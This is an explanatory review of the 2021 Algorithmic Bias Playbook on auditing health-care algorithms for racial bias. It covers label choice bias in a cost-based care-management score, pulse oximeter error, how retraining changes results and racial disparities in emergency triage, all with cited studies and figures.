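# The Algorithmic Bias Playbook (Chicago Booth Center for Applied AI, 2021)

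## What the playbook is, how it defines bias, and how it lists algorithms

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, is a free guide of about 20 pages for organizations that use algorithms in health care. It gives steps for checking whether those algorithms serve some groups of patients worse than others, with race as the main concern, and for repairing or dropping the ones that do. The Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business released it in June 2021.

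Two of the playbook's six authors are academics well known for work on algorithmic bias: Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sendhil Mullainathan, a Booth professor who was then the center's faculty director. Emily Joy Bembeneck ran the center. According to UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, the other three worked outside universities: Rebecca Nissan at ideas42, a nonprofit that applies behavioral science; Michael Stern at Forward, a health care startup; and Stephanie Eaneff at Woebot Health, which offers mental health support online.

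The playbook grew out of a study that Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two co-authors published in *Science* in October 2019, which found racial bias in a widely used algorithm for choosing patients for extra care. New York State began investigating one major health system's use of the algorithm, and in November 2019 the center founded the Algorithmic Bias Initiative to help organizations examine their own algorithms. "People came to us," Bembeneck said in Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay*. By 2021 the authors had worked with what they describe as dozens of providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They thank by name Blue Cross Blue Shield of North Carolina, the Office of IDEaS in the emergency medicine department of Brigham & Women's Hospital, Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, "Independence Blue Shield" and SymphonyRM. They leave others unnamed, including some public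 officials.

Obermeyer and colleagues wrote the playbook for three audiences. Senior executives get advice on oversight. Technical teams that build or buy algorithms get help with the choices that determine whether an algorithm is biased. Policymakers and regulators get a definition of bias they can use in guidance to industry or in investigations after the fact.

*The Algorithmic Bias Playbook* calls itself a "living document" and promises updates, as well as a regular conference from the fall of 2021. A conference took place on April 4–5, 2022, with panels on privacy, data standards and accreditation, according to Chicago Booth's *Conference on Applied AI 2022*. There is no sign of a revised playbook. In 2026 the center still offered it free behind a sign-up form, on a page titled Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, and Chicago Booth's description of it still repeated sentences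 from the 2021 introduction. Chicago Booth's *Meet Our Team* lists Sanjog Misra, a marketing professor, in Mullainathan's old post. The advice in the playbook offered today probably dates from June 2021.

### Same score, same need

Researchers have proposed many definitions of algorithmic bias. Obermeyer and colleagues choose one for situations where a health system has fewer tests, treatments or program places than patients who might use them, and a score helps someone decide who gets what. They argue that two people who get the same score from an algorithm should have the same basic needs, whatever their skin color or other sensitive attributes. They consider an algorithm biased if it fails this test. The definition does not depend on intent or on whether the algorithm has access to a patient's race.

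A *label* is the variable that a model learns to predict from past cases. In a model that forecasts heart failure, for instance, the label may be whether a doctor's office billed an insurer using the code for heart failure.

A *proxy* is a measurable variable that stands in for one that can't be measured directly or hasn't been measured. The playbook draws a parallel with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system's minimum height and weight for job applicants. The job required strength, but the prison system used body size as a proxy instead of testing applicants' strength, and so discriminated against women.

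The *ideal target* is what an algorithm should predict, given the decision it informs, and the *actual target* is what it does predict. Many clinics, for example, use algorithms to predict which patients will miss an appointment. The ideal target is a patient's free choice not to come, but the actual target is any missed appointment, including one missed because the bus never arrived.

*Calibration across groups* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If 30 of every 100 Black patients with a score of 8 miss their appointment, then 30 of every 100 White patients with a score of 8 should miss theirs.

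The playbook's definition of bias is close to calibration, but it measures calibration against the ideal target. Let *N* be a patient's need for care and *C* the care the patient uses, in the same units. Suppose that people in group A use as much care as they need, so that *C* = *N*, while barriers to access reduce use in group B by a fixed amount, so that *C* = *N* − *d*. An algorithm that predicts *C* perfectly is calibrated for use, because people with a score of *s* use *s* units of care in both groups. But at that score, people in group A need *s* units and people in group B need *s* + *d*, so group B is sicker at the same score. Mullainathan (2021) made this argument in a slide presentation a month before the playbook came out, saying that because Black patients use less care at every level of health, an accurate prediction of use is a biased prediction of health.

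Bias can also be defined by error rates instead of calibration. The best-known dispute over the two definitions, which *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* recounts, concerns COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics compared error rates and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as White ones. Equal calibration and equal error rates can be mathematically incompatible. For example, a score might have two values, with 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers needing help in both groups. Group A has 50 high scorers and 50 low scorers, and group B has 25 and 75. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the low scorers include 10 of the 40 people in group A who need help and 15 of the 30 in group B. The algorithm therefore misses a quarter of the people who need help in group A and half of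 those in group B.

Obermeyer and colleagues settle this dispute case by case, according to the decision being made. They think calibration matters most where places are scarce and expensive, because giving one to a patient who does not need it takes it from a patient who does. For emergency triage, they put more weight on missed cases.

### Missing the right target, or aiming at the wrong one

The playbook divides the causes of bias into two types. In the first, an algorithm aims at the right target but misses it for some groups, often because its developers trained or tested it on too narrow a population. One example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a fingertip to estimate blood oxygen. The target is right because doctors want to know a patient's blood oxygen. But Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that the devices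 performed poorly in Black patients. The playbook explains that this probably happened because developers had trained the algorithm on mostly White patients.

That explanation now looks incomplete. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) traces the error to the light source. An oximeter compares how much red and how much infrared light gets through the finger, then converts the ratio into an oxygen reading using constants that the maker fits to a group of test subjects. The LEDs in commercial devices emit a spread of wavelengths. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood has shifted toward longer wavelengths, where blood with and without oxygen looks more alike. This lowers the ratio, which raises the reading. Since about 85% of the usual test subjects have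 light skin, the constants suit light skin, and patients with darker skin get readings that are too high.

Benner and colleagues used published averages for the error and its spread to calculate the chance that a patient with a reading of 94% has a true oxygen level below 88%, which is dangerously low. The chance is 7% for a White patient and 14% for a Black patient, so in the playbook's terms, the same score corresponds to different levels of need.

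The two accounts disagree about the remedy, however. Obermeyer and colleagues say that better data can improve an algorithm whose fault is unrepresentative training data. Benner and colleagues argue that a more diverse set of test subjects would only change which patients get wrong readings, because constants that suited dark skin would produce false alarms in people with light skin. They propose a light source with a single wavelength. By their model, this would reduce the share of patients with undetected low oxygen from 5.4% to 0.9% among Black patients and from 2.6% to 0.9% among White patients. The 0.9% figure is a projection, made by extending a straight line through two group averages to skin with no melanin. The physical argument does not depend on it, and is a good reason to doubt that training on more diverse patients is a general cure for the first kind of bias, since the fault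 is sometimes in the instrument.

The problem has persisted since 2021. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft recommendations for testing pulse oximeters, partly out of concern about skin pigmentation (*Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, 2025). Errors also affect other diagnoses. Sleep clinics use oximeters to count the breathing interruptions that define sleep apnea. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham found oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in White ones.

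The playbook's second cause of bias is *label choice bias*, which occurs when an algorithm predicts the wrong target and the gap between the actual and ideal targets is wider for some groups than for others. In the standard example, the *Science* study, developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained their algorithms to predict health care costs, which are lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. The authors see the same pattern outside medicine, where lenders have data on income but not on creditworthiness, and courts have data on arrests but not on crimes.

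Analysts have tended to overlook this kind of error. A common assumption is that a proxy differs from the real thing only by random noise, which would average out. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points to evidence that it often does not, for instance in the relationship between offending and arrest. (The terms vary from one author to the next. The playbook links label choice bias to what other researchers call "measurement bias", while *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* uses that term for faulty oximeter readings and calls the use of a bad proxy "labeling bias".)

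Obermeyer and colleagues say that label choice bias is "far more common" than the first kind. They may well be right, but they base the claim on their consulting experience and do not say how many algorithms they examined or how many had each fault. Their table of six examples, all of which they rate as high-risk, illustrates label choice bias but cannot show how common it is. Their clients may also be unrepresentative, since many came to them because of a famous study of label choice bias and may be more likely than others to have an algorithm of that sort.

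The playbook says that no basic check will reveal bias from mismeasured proxies, and that a person has to spell out the ideal target first. This is a stronger claim than the one in a companion paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021), which calls such bias harder to detect than other kinds. The playbook's claim holds for a check that compares predictions with recorded costs, because that check can only show whether the algorithm predicts costs.

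Later work has narrowed the claim a little. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests AEquity, a metric that compares how learnable the data are for different groups. Among patients whom a model ranked as high-risk by total cost, the metric differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients. When the model ranked patients by chronic conditions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. So a statistical tool can indicate that one label is worse than another, but a person still had to suggest chronic conditions as the alternative. Among lower-risk patients, the metric also differed by race whichever label the researchers used.

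### Making the list

The procedure has four steps. First, the organization lists all the algorithms it uses or is developing. Second, it screens each one for bias relative to the algorithm's ideal target. Third, it retrains the biased algorithms, or suspends those it cannot fix. Fourth, it sets up rules and a permanent team to prevent future bias.

Step 1 is to list an organization's algorithms, and Obermeyer and colleagues warn that it can be hard to know where to begin. Often an organization has no central record of its algorithms, and different departments own them for different purposes. The playbook deliberately defines an algorithm broadly, as any quantitative information that someone presents to a decision-maker to inform a decision. This definition covers APACHE II, a simple rule-based score that estimates a patient's risk of death, as well as models that read x-rays or forecast costs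 from years of insurance claims. It also covers administrative tools, such as those that predict missed appointments, which a list of "clinical AI" would leave out.

The playbook's broad definition of an algorithm makes sense, because a crude score can ration care as effectively as a neural network can. But the word "quantitative" is now too restrictive. A language model that summarizes a patient's chart may sway a doctor without producing any number, and a literal reading of the definition would leave it off the list. An organization that follows the playbook now would do better to drop the word.

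To fill the list, the playbook recommends talking to as many people as possible who use data in decisions, including clinicians, researchers, managers, administrators, engineers, IT specialists and patients. The interviews can be structured or informal, but the questions should be open-ended, because people may not realize that a tool they rely on is an algorithm. Asking what decisions a person makes and what helps them make those decisions therefore works better than opening with "Which algorithms do you use?" The interviewer should communicate well and have experience of similar workplaces.

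A search of the organization's databases can supplement the interviews. Health record systems often store risk scores next to laboratory results, so the authors suggest looking for variables whose names contain words such as "score", "index", "risk", "predict" or "tool". A match shows only that a score exists, so someone then has to find the people who use it and ask what they do with it. Interviewers also have to ask about scores that are never stored, such as one that a nurse works out on a website and doesn't enter, because the search will miss them.

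The playbook also gives responsibility for the list to a *steward* in top management, because algorithms affect the whole organization and the steward should have a say in its broad strategy. The idea comes from a 2020 article in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, in which Eaneff, Obermeyer and Atul Butte argued for "algorithmic stewardship". Other writers have since used the term broadly. In *Algor-ethics*, an article on AI in critical care, stewardship covers a system's whole life, from training and validation to continuing evaluation in use.

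Obermeyer and colleagues want the steward to work with a committee of insiders and outsiders that is diverse in race and gender and includes clinicians, data scientists, business analysts, bioethicists and social scientists. They particularly want members from the groups whose treatment the organization expects to examine. Their model is a health plan whose ethics program brought together providers, employers, policymakers and patients. That committee wrote a framework for using and buying algorithms, then revised it until it was practical. Once the list of current algorithms is complete, the steward's team may add retired algorithms and ideas for new ones, marked as such.

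The playbook doesn't estimate how long any of this takes or how many algorithms a typical hospital will find, which an executive would want to know before deciding whether to start. Hospitals still need such lists. According to the California Health Care Foundation, clinical algorithms that use race remain embedded in the state's health record systems, laboratories, clinical guidelines and vendor tools, with no consistent system-level inventory or oversight. It adds that responsibility for them is split among clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and payers. A hospital's steward can therefore list such a tool but may have no power to change it.

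## The care-management algorithm: finding the bias and retraining

The playbook works through one example at length, an algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs. These programs pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. In their 2019 *Science* study of the algorithm, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to data that outside researchers rarely see: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the variable it was trained to predict, and records of the patients' later outcomes.

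The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each patient received a new risk score every year. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

### What the "risk engine" predicts

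In Step 2A, the playbook asks readers to imagine working at an accountable care organization, a health system responsible for both its patients' care and the cost of that care. The inventory includes a tool that the population health team calls a "risk engine". Asked which variable it predicts, the team's leader says only that it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material gives the actual target, which is a patient's total medical spending over the next year.

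The ideal target depends on the decision the score informs. The team fast-tracks the top few percent of patients into extra help and screens out those at the bottom, so the algorithm should predict health needs that extra help could address.

Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people generally cost more, and saving money is one of the program's aims. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since all the patients were insured. The researchers point instead to obstacles such as transport, work and child care,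 and to patients' relationships with their doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they were sicker. They averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients. An analyst who looked only at average spending might miss the bias and conclude that a cost-based score favors Black patients.

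Step 2A ends with a table row listing the algorithm's name, its ideal target, its actual target and the expected risk of bias. The expected risk is only a hypothesis, which Step 2B tests. The playbook's table of examples draws on the companion paper by Mullainathan and Obermeyer.

### Equal cost, unequal need

In Step 2B, an organization first chooses which groups to compare. Race is the running example, but the playbook also suggests language, disability, rural residence and overlapping groups. Some organizations have no record of their patients' race. If they chose not to collect it, the playbook urges them to start if they can, and otherwise to estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). BISG uses the racial makeup of people with the patient's surname and of the patient's neighborhood to estimate the probability that the patient belongs to each race.

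The playbook notes that BISG is better for estimates about groups than for labeling individuals. Mistakes in assigning race also tend to mix the groups, which makes a real gap look smaller. A hospital that finds no gap using inferred race therefore has weaker evidence than one that finds none using patients' self-reported race, which the *Science* team used.

Next, the analyst compares the population the algorithm was trained on with the one it now serves, checking how the groups are defined and how large each group is in both. A vendor may not share this information, but the playbook tells buyers to ask for it.

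Then comes calibration. Let *R* be the score, *C* a patient's cost in the following year and *N*, as before, the patient's need. The first test is whether average cost is equal at each score:

E[*C* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*C* | *R* = *r*, White] for every score *r*

The algorithm roughly passed this check, so an auditor who stopped here would have cleared it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

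The second test replaces cost with need:

E[*N* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*N* | *R* = *r*, White] for every score *r*

The playbook offers a diagnostic graph for this test. The analyst bins patients by score percentile or decile along the horizontal axis and plots each group's average need in each bin, with 95% confidence intervals. If the groups' lines coincide, the algorithm passes. If the graph is unclear, the analyst can run a statistical test at the score where the decision is made.

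Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured need mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to qualify automatically. At the cutoff, the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients.

Even when the algorithm predicts cost perfectly, unequal spending can mean that Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient, so the algorithm passes the first test but fails the second.

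Predicting conditions instead would reverse the results. Black and White patients predicted to have five conditions would all have five, but the White patients would cost $10,000 and the Black patients $8,000. As long as spending per condition differs between the two groups, no algorithm can pass both tests, so the health system has to decide which one matters.

The researchers repeated the comparison with other measures of health. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The team used results from other studies to calculate that these gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%. The paper describes Black patients as less healthy on every marker at any score, while the playbook more cautiously reports the pattern for "most lab values and most percentiles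 of risk".

### Changing the label

In Step 3A, the organization retrains the algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target, starting with whichever variable exposed the bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tried this by building three models that differed only in their label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. None used race as an input. The team trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

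| Label | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the high-priority group. The new group also accounted for about 40% more of the chronic conditions, almost as much of the avoidable cost, and about a quarter less of the total cost. The drop in total cost matters little if the program exists to help sick people. This is good evidence that a better label can require little sacrifice. But when the number of places is fixed, some patients with high costs and fewer conditions lose theirs, so the playbook's claim that retrained algorithms "just work better,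 for everyone" can't be literally true.

The playbook suggests redrawing the graph and tracking each group's share before and after a change. The share is a less reliable guide than the graph, as Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) show in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* with data from a lung cancer screening trial. About 74% of Black participants and 62% of White participants had a risk above the recommended threshold for screening. Equalizing the rates at 62% would deny screening to Black people who could expect to benefit. A higher Black share in the care-management program is an improvement because the patients who gain places are sicker than those who lose them.

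The 14% starting point comes from the researchers' own cost model. The commercial algorithm's top group was 17.7% Black, and the paper's best-known figure, a rise from that share to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This measures the size of the disparity, but the swaps relied on health outcomes that no algorithm would have in advance. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5%. The figure also seems to depend on the details of the simulation, since *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a slide presentation by Mullainathan, gives 36.1% for the same kind of simulation from the same starting point.

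Neither the simulation nor the retraining changed who received care, because the models only re-ranked past patients. Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023) suggest otherwise in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, where they write that the new algorithms "significantly increased access to disease management resources for Black patients".

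Actual enrollment was 19.2% Black, since doctors made many of the decisions. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in their own test (*P* = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The hospital could therefore have enrolled a much higher share of Black patients without replacing the commercial score.

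After the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, the company repeated their analysis on a larger, national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, which shows that the problem went beyond one hospital. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, and the paper describes a rollout only as a goal.

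### Illness on record, need and benefit

The playbook acknowledges that chronic conditions are a biased label too, because a doctor has to see patients to diagnose them, and that blood pressure readings exist only for people who show up. This matters little for detecting bias in the cost-based score. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is larger than the one the researchers found.

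The objection is more serious for retraining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors record every condition in White patients but only four-fifths of those in Black patients. A White patient with four recorded conditions then has four conditions, while a Black patient with four recorded conditions has five. A model that predicted recorded conditions perfectly would leave the same gap as the cost model in the earlier example.

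The playbook recommends checking the score against as many measures of need as possible. This works best when the measures have different faults, but diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings share the fault of requiring a visit. Data collected outside ordinary care would provide a stronger check. For instance, Coots and colleagues build a diabetes model on a national health survey that gives participants a blood test, so their label can include people with undiagnosed diabetes. Few hospitals have similar data for their own patients.

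The playbook's procedure also risks becoming circular. A model retrained on chronic conditions will tend to look well calibrated when the analyst plots chronic conditions against its score, just as the cost model looked well calibrated on cost. A hospital should keep at least one measure of need out of the training label and use it to evaluate the new model. The playbook doesn't include this step, although an organization that has gathered several measures could easily add it.

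Even a perfect measure of need might not identify the patients who would benefit most from the program. A patient's benefit is the difference between their future health with the program and without it, and nobody can observe both. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues acknowledge that finding these patients is a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the neediest benefit most. But someone with six conditions that nurses can't do much about may gain less than someone with two badly controlled ones.

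The playbook includes benefit in its ideal target but then measures need. Avoidable cost is its best way to address this gap. According to the *Science* paper, care-management programs work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration that requires very expensive care, so a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays may come closer to benefit than one that counts diagnoses. But hospital use also depends on access. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the racial difference on the AEquity metric among high-risk patients remained significant with avoidable cost but not with chronic conditions.

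The choice between the two labels therefore involves a trade-off, and it affects who gets a place in the program. The high-priority group was 21% Black with one label and 27% Black with the other. A trial that offered the program to a random selection of eligible patients would show who benefits. Without such a trial, the case for using chronic conditions rests on a plausible assumption. The case against total cost is much stronger, because total cost includes care that patients received whether or not the program could have helped them.

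### Targets before inputs

The playbook advises looking at a biased algorithm's target before removing race from its inputs, which many people would expect to be the first step. Race or zip code may help an algorithm predict its ideal target more accurately, but the playbook says an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables". The commercial algorithm supports this advice, since it was biased even though it never used race.

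Inputs still matter more than that sentence suggests. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel prove that extra information can make predictions worse when the label is biased. Let *Y* be true need, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the inputs already in the model and *Z* a possible addition. Let *Ŷ* be the model's prediction of the proxy from both *X* and *Z*. Adding *Z* changes the mean squared error, measured against true need, by

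E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*)] − E[Var(*Y*′ | *X*, *Z*)] − 2E[Cov(*Ŷ*, *Y* | *X*)]

The first two terms together measure how far *Z* moves the predictions, and they can only add to the error. The last term reduces the error if those movements follow true need. When the prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out lowers the error if, among patients with the same *X*, its correlations with the proxy and with true need have opposite signs.

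Adding race to a model that predicts cost would probably make it worse at identifying need, because Black patients tend to have lower spending than White patients with the same recorded health. The model would therefore predict lower costs for Black patients, even if they need at least as much care. Race could still improve a model that predicts need.

The researchers tested the idea on a synthetic dataset that the *Science* team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including race, age, sex and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black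 patients at every program size.

So an organization that has only a cost label can reduce the harm by choosing inputs carefully. This qualifies the playbook's advice but doesn't overturn it, since Zanger-Tishler and colleagues agree that collecting the true label is the most direct remedy. Their rule is also hard to apply without that label, because an analyst with no measure of need has to guess how each input relates to need. They suggest obtaining the true label for a small group of patients and using that group's data to choose the inputs.

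Kidney function is a contrasting case for the playbook's advice because the target is right but race is a disputed input. Older equations estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for otherwise similar patients. Coots and colleagues argue that this adjustment kept the estimates accurate, and that simply dropping it made Black patients look sicker than they probably were. Tipton and colleagues report that removing race would qualify more Black patients for a kidney transplant, but that one study estimated 38% would receive lower doses of common drugs. Researchers have since replaced race with cystatin C, a substance measured in the blood, and obtained estimates that are roughly calibrated across groups.

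Even when including race makes predictions more accurate, patients may gain little. In the diabetes example, Coots and colleagues found that models with and without race gave 94% of people the same screening recommendation. Most of the others were close to the threshold, where screening does little good or harm on balance. Including race raised the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2%.

### Evidence on new labels elsewhere

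The playbook's preferred remedy, changing the outcome an algorithm predicts, has had few tests outside the original case. Tipton and colleagues found 44 studies of ways to reduce racial bias in health care algorithms. Twenty-four removed race from the algorithm, and the 2019 *Science* study is the only one they describe as changing the predicted outcome. Only one of the 44 was a randomized trial, and it tested adding genetic information to an algorithm for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The reviewers could not tell whether any type of remedy generally works better than the others.

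Other support comes largely from the same people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues write that training on the true label has reduced racial inequities, citing three papers that Mullainathan and Obermeyer both co-wrote. This doesn't make the results wrong, but independent teams have done little to show how often a better label is available or how much it helps.

Heart disease risk scores are a partial comparison. The Framingham Risk Score predicted coronary heart disease, but doctors used it to judge cardiovascular risk in general. It left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. According to Coots and colleagues, the equations that many doctors adopted later added stroke but still omitted heart failure, which the American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include. Yet one study estimated that switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer US adults eligible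 for statins and blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than White adults. PREVENT also drops race as an input and corrects the overestimation of everyone's risk, so this estimate doesn't show the effect of adding heart failure alone.

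## Emergency triage, diabetes testing and cases where retraining falls short

When a patient arrives at an emergency department, a nurse has a few minutes to decide how soon a doctor should see them. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, from I (needs lifesaving treatment at once) to V (least urgent). Obermeyer and colleagues say nearly every department uses it, while Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, put the share at over 70%.

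The nurse first identifies patients who are in immediate danger or at high risk and assigns them to level I or II. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the visit will require, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs. Two or more types mean level III, one means level IV and none means level V.

The playbook gives the ideal target for triage as a medical condition that needs immediate attention. It describes work with a large academic medical center that suspected the resource forecast was biased, because the care patients receive depends on their race and insurance as well as on how ill they are. But the forecast can't fully explain a missed emergency. If a patient with a heart attack is assigned to level III, the nurse failed to recognize the danger before counting any resources, and replacing the forecast wouldn't correct that error.

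To measure the ideal target, the team asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the high-acuity conditions they wouldn't want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory studies and outcomes identifiable in the hospital's electronic records. By this measure, the ESI caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients, though the playbook gives no figure for the difference.

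### What a missed case costs

Obermeyer and colleagues judge the ESI mainly by its *recall*, or sensitivity, which is the share of true cases that an algorithm catches. They favor recall because a doctor loses little time by quickly assessing someone who turns out not to need urgent care, while a stroke patient left in the waiting room may suffer permanent harm.

A little algebra shows how far this can go. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a critical condition, *M* the harm of missing it and *F* the cost of an unneeded assessment. Sending the patient ahead is worthwhile when

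*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as an unneeded assessment, the threshold is 1%. The rule would still be right even if most of the patients sent ahead turned out to be fine.

In a care-management program, *F* is much larger because places are scarce, so the playbook puts calibration first there.

The two measures conflict less than this suggests. The triage rule only works if *p* is accurate for everyone. If nurses or software estimate a Black patient's risk at half its true value, someone with a 1.5% risk falls below the 1% threshold and waits. A crowded department can also assess only some patients quickly. A hospital could achieve perfect recall by marking every patient as urgent, but the critical ones would then wait in the same queue as everyone else. Comparisons of recall between two triage systems should therefore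 hold constant the share of patients each sends ahead, a condition the playbook doesn't mention.

### Triage errors by race

Sax and colleagues provide the numbers that the playbook lacks, though from different hospitals. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Through rounds of discussion, five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on a list of treatments and events that mark a patient as critical, such as a breathing tube or admission to intensive care. The researchers refined the definitions on more than 400 patient records. On 200 further records, clinicians who couldn't see the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

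The ESI placed only 65.9% of patients of all races who turned out to need critical treatment in levels I or II. *Undertriage*, which means giving a patient too low a priority at any level, occurred in 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of White patients' visits. After adjustment for age, vital signs, other illnesses and several other factors, the risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher for Black patients.

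Black patients also had a 4.6% higher risk of *overtriage*, or being given too high a priority. If nurses had rated all Black patients as less urgent than they were, overtriage would have fallen. Triage may be less accurate for Black patients in both directions. The study's definitions may also explain the result, because they count most patients as overtriaged if they used fewer than two types of resource. If doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients, those patients would look overtriaged whatever their condition. The definition of a critical case has a similar weakness, because it relies on the treatment a patient received. If both the nurse and the doctors missed an emergency, the patient would count as correctly triaged.

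Two studies from Boston-area hospitals are relevant to the playbook's concerns about resources. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, studied one academic emergency department. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, studied 249,829 visits to seven departments in the Mass General Brigham network. The emergency department at Brigham & Women's, which is thanked in the playbook and may be the playbook's unnamed partner, belongs to that network. Both studies compared patients who came in with the same symptom and measured the intensity of care in work relative value units, a US billing measure of a doctor's effort.

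| Patients with chest pain | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average ESI level, one department | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Average ESI level, seven departments | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| Work units per visit, one department | 3.35 | 3.56 |
| Work units per visit, seven departments | 4.32 | 3.55 |

A higher ESI level means a less urgent case, so nurses in both studies rated Black patients with chest pain as less urgent than White patients. The same was true of the other symptoms, except for shortness of breath in the larger study. But the single department gave more intensive care to White patients, while the network gave more to Black patients. Resource use varies by race, as Obermeyer and colleagues warned, but the direction seems to depend on the hospital, so a hospital can't assume that an audit done elsewhere applies to its own patients.

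Neither study measured how ill the patients were. White patients in the network had a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients. Age doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap persisted for four of the five symptoms among patients under 50.

Correcting the ESI score might not eliminate disparities in waiting times. *Emergency Department Wait Times for Urgent Evaluation by Race, Ethnicity, and Language*, a study of about 100,000 visits to a hospital where doctors see other signs of urgency besides the ESI, found longer delays for Black, Hispanic and non-English-preferring patients. In Salt Lake City, *Racial Disparities in Door-to-Clinician Time for Cardiac Chest Pain* found racial gaps in waiting time even among patients whose chest pain proved to be cardiac. Its design resembles the playbook's because it starts with a condition nobody would want to miss.

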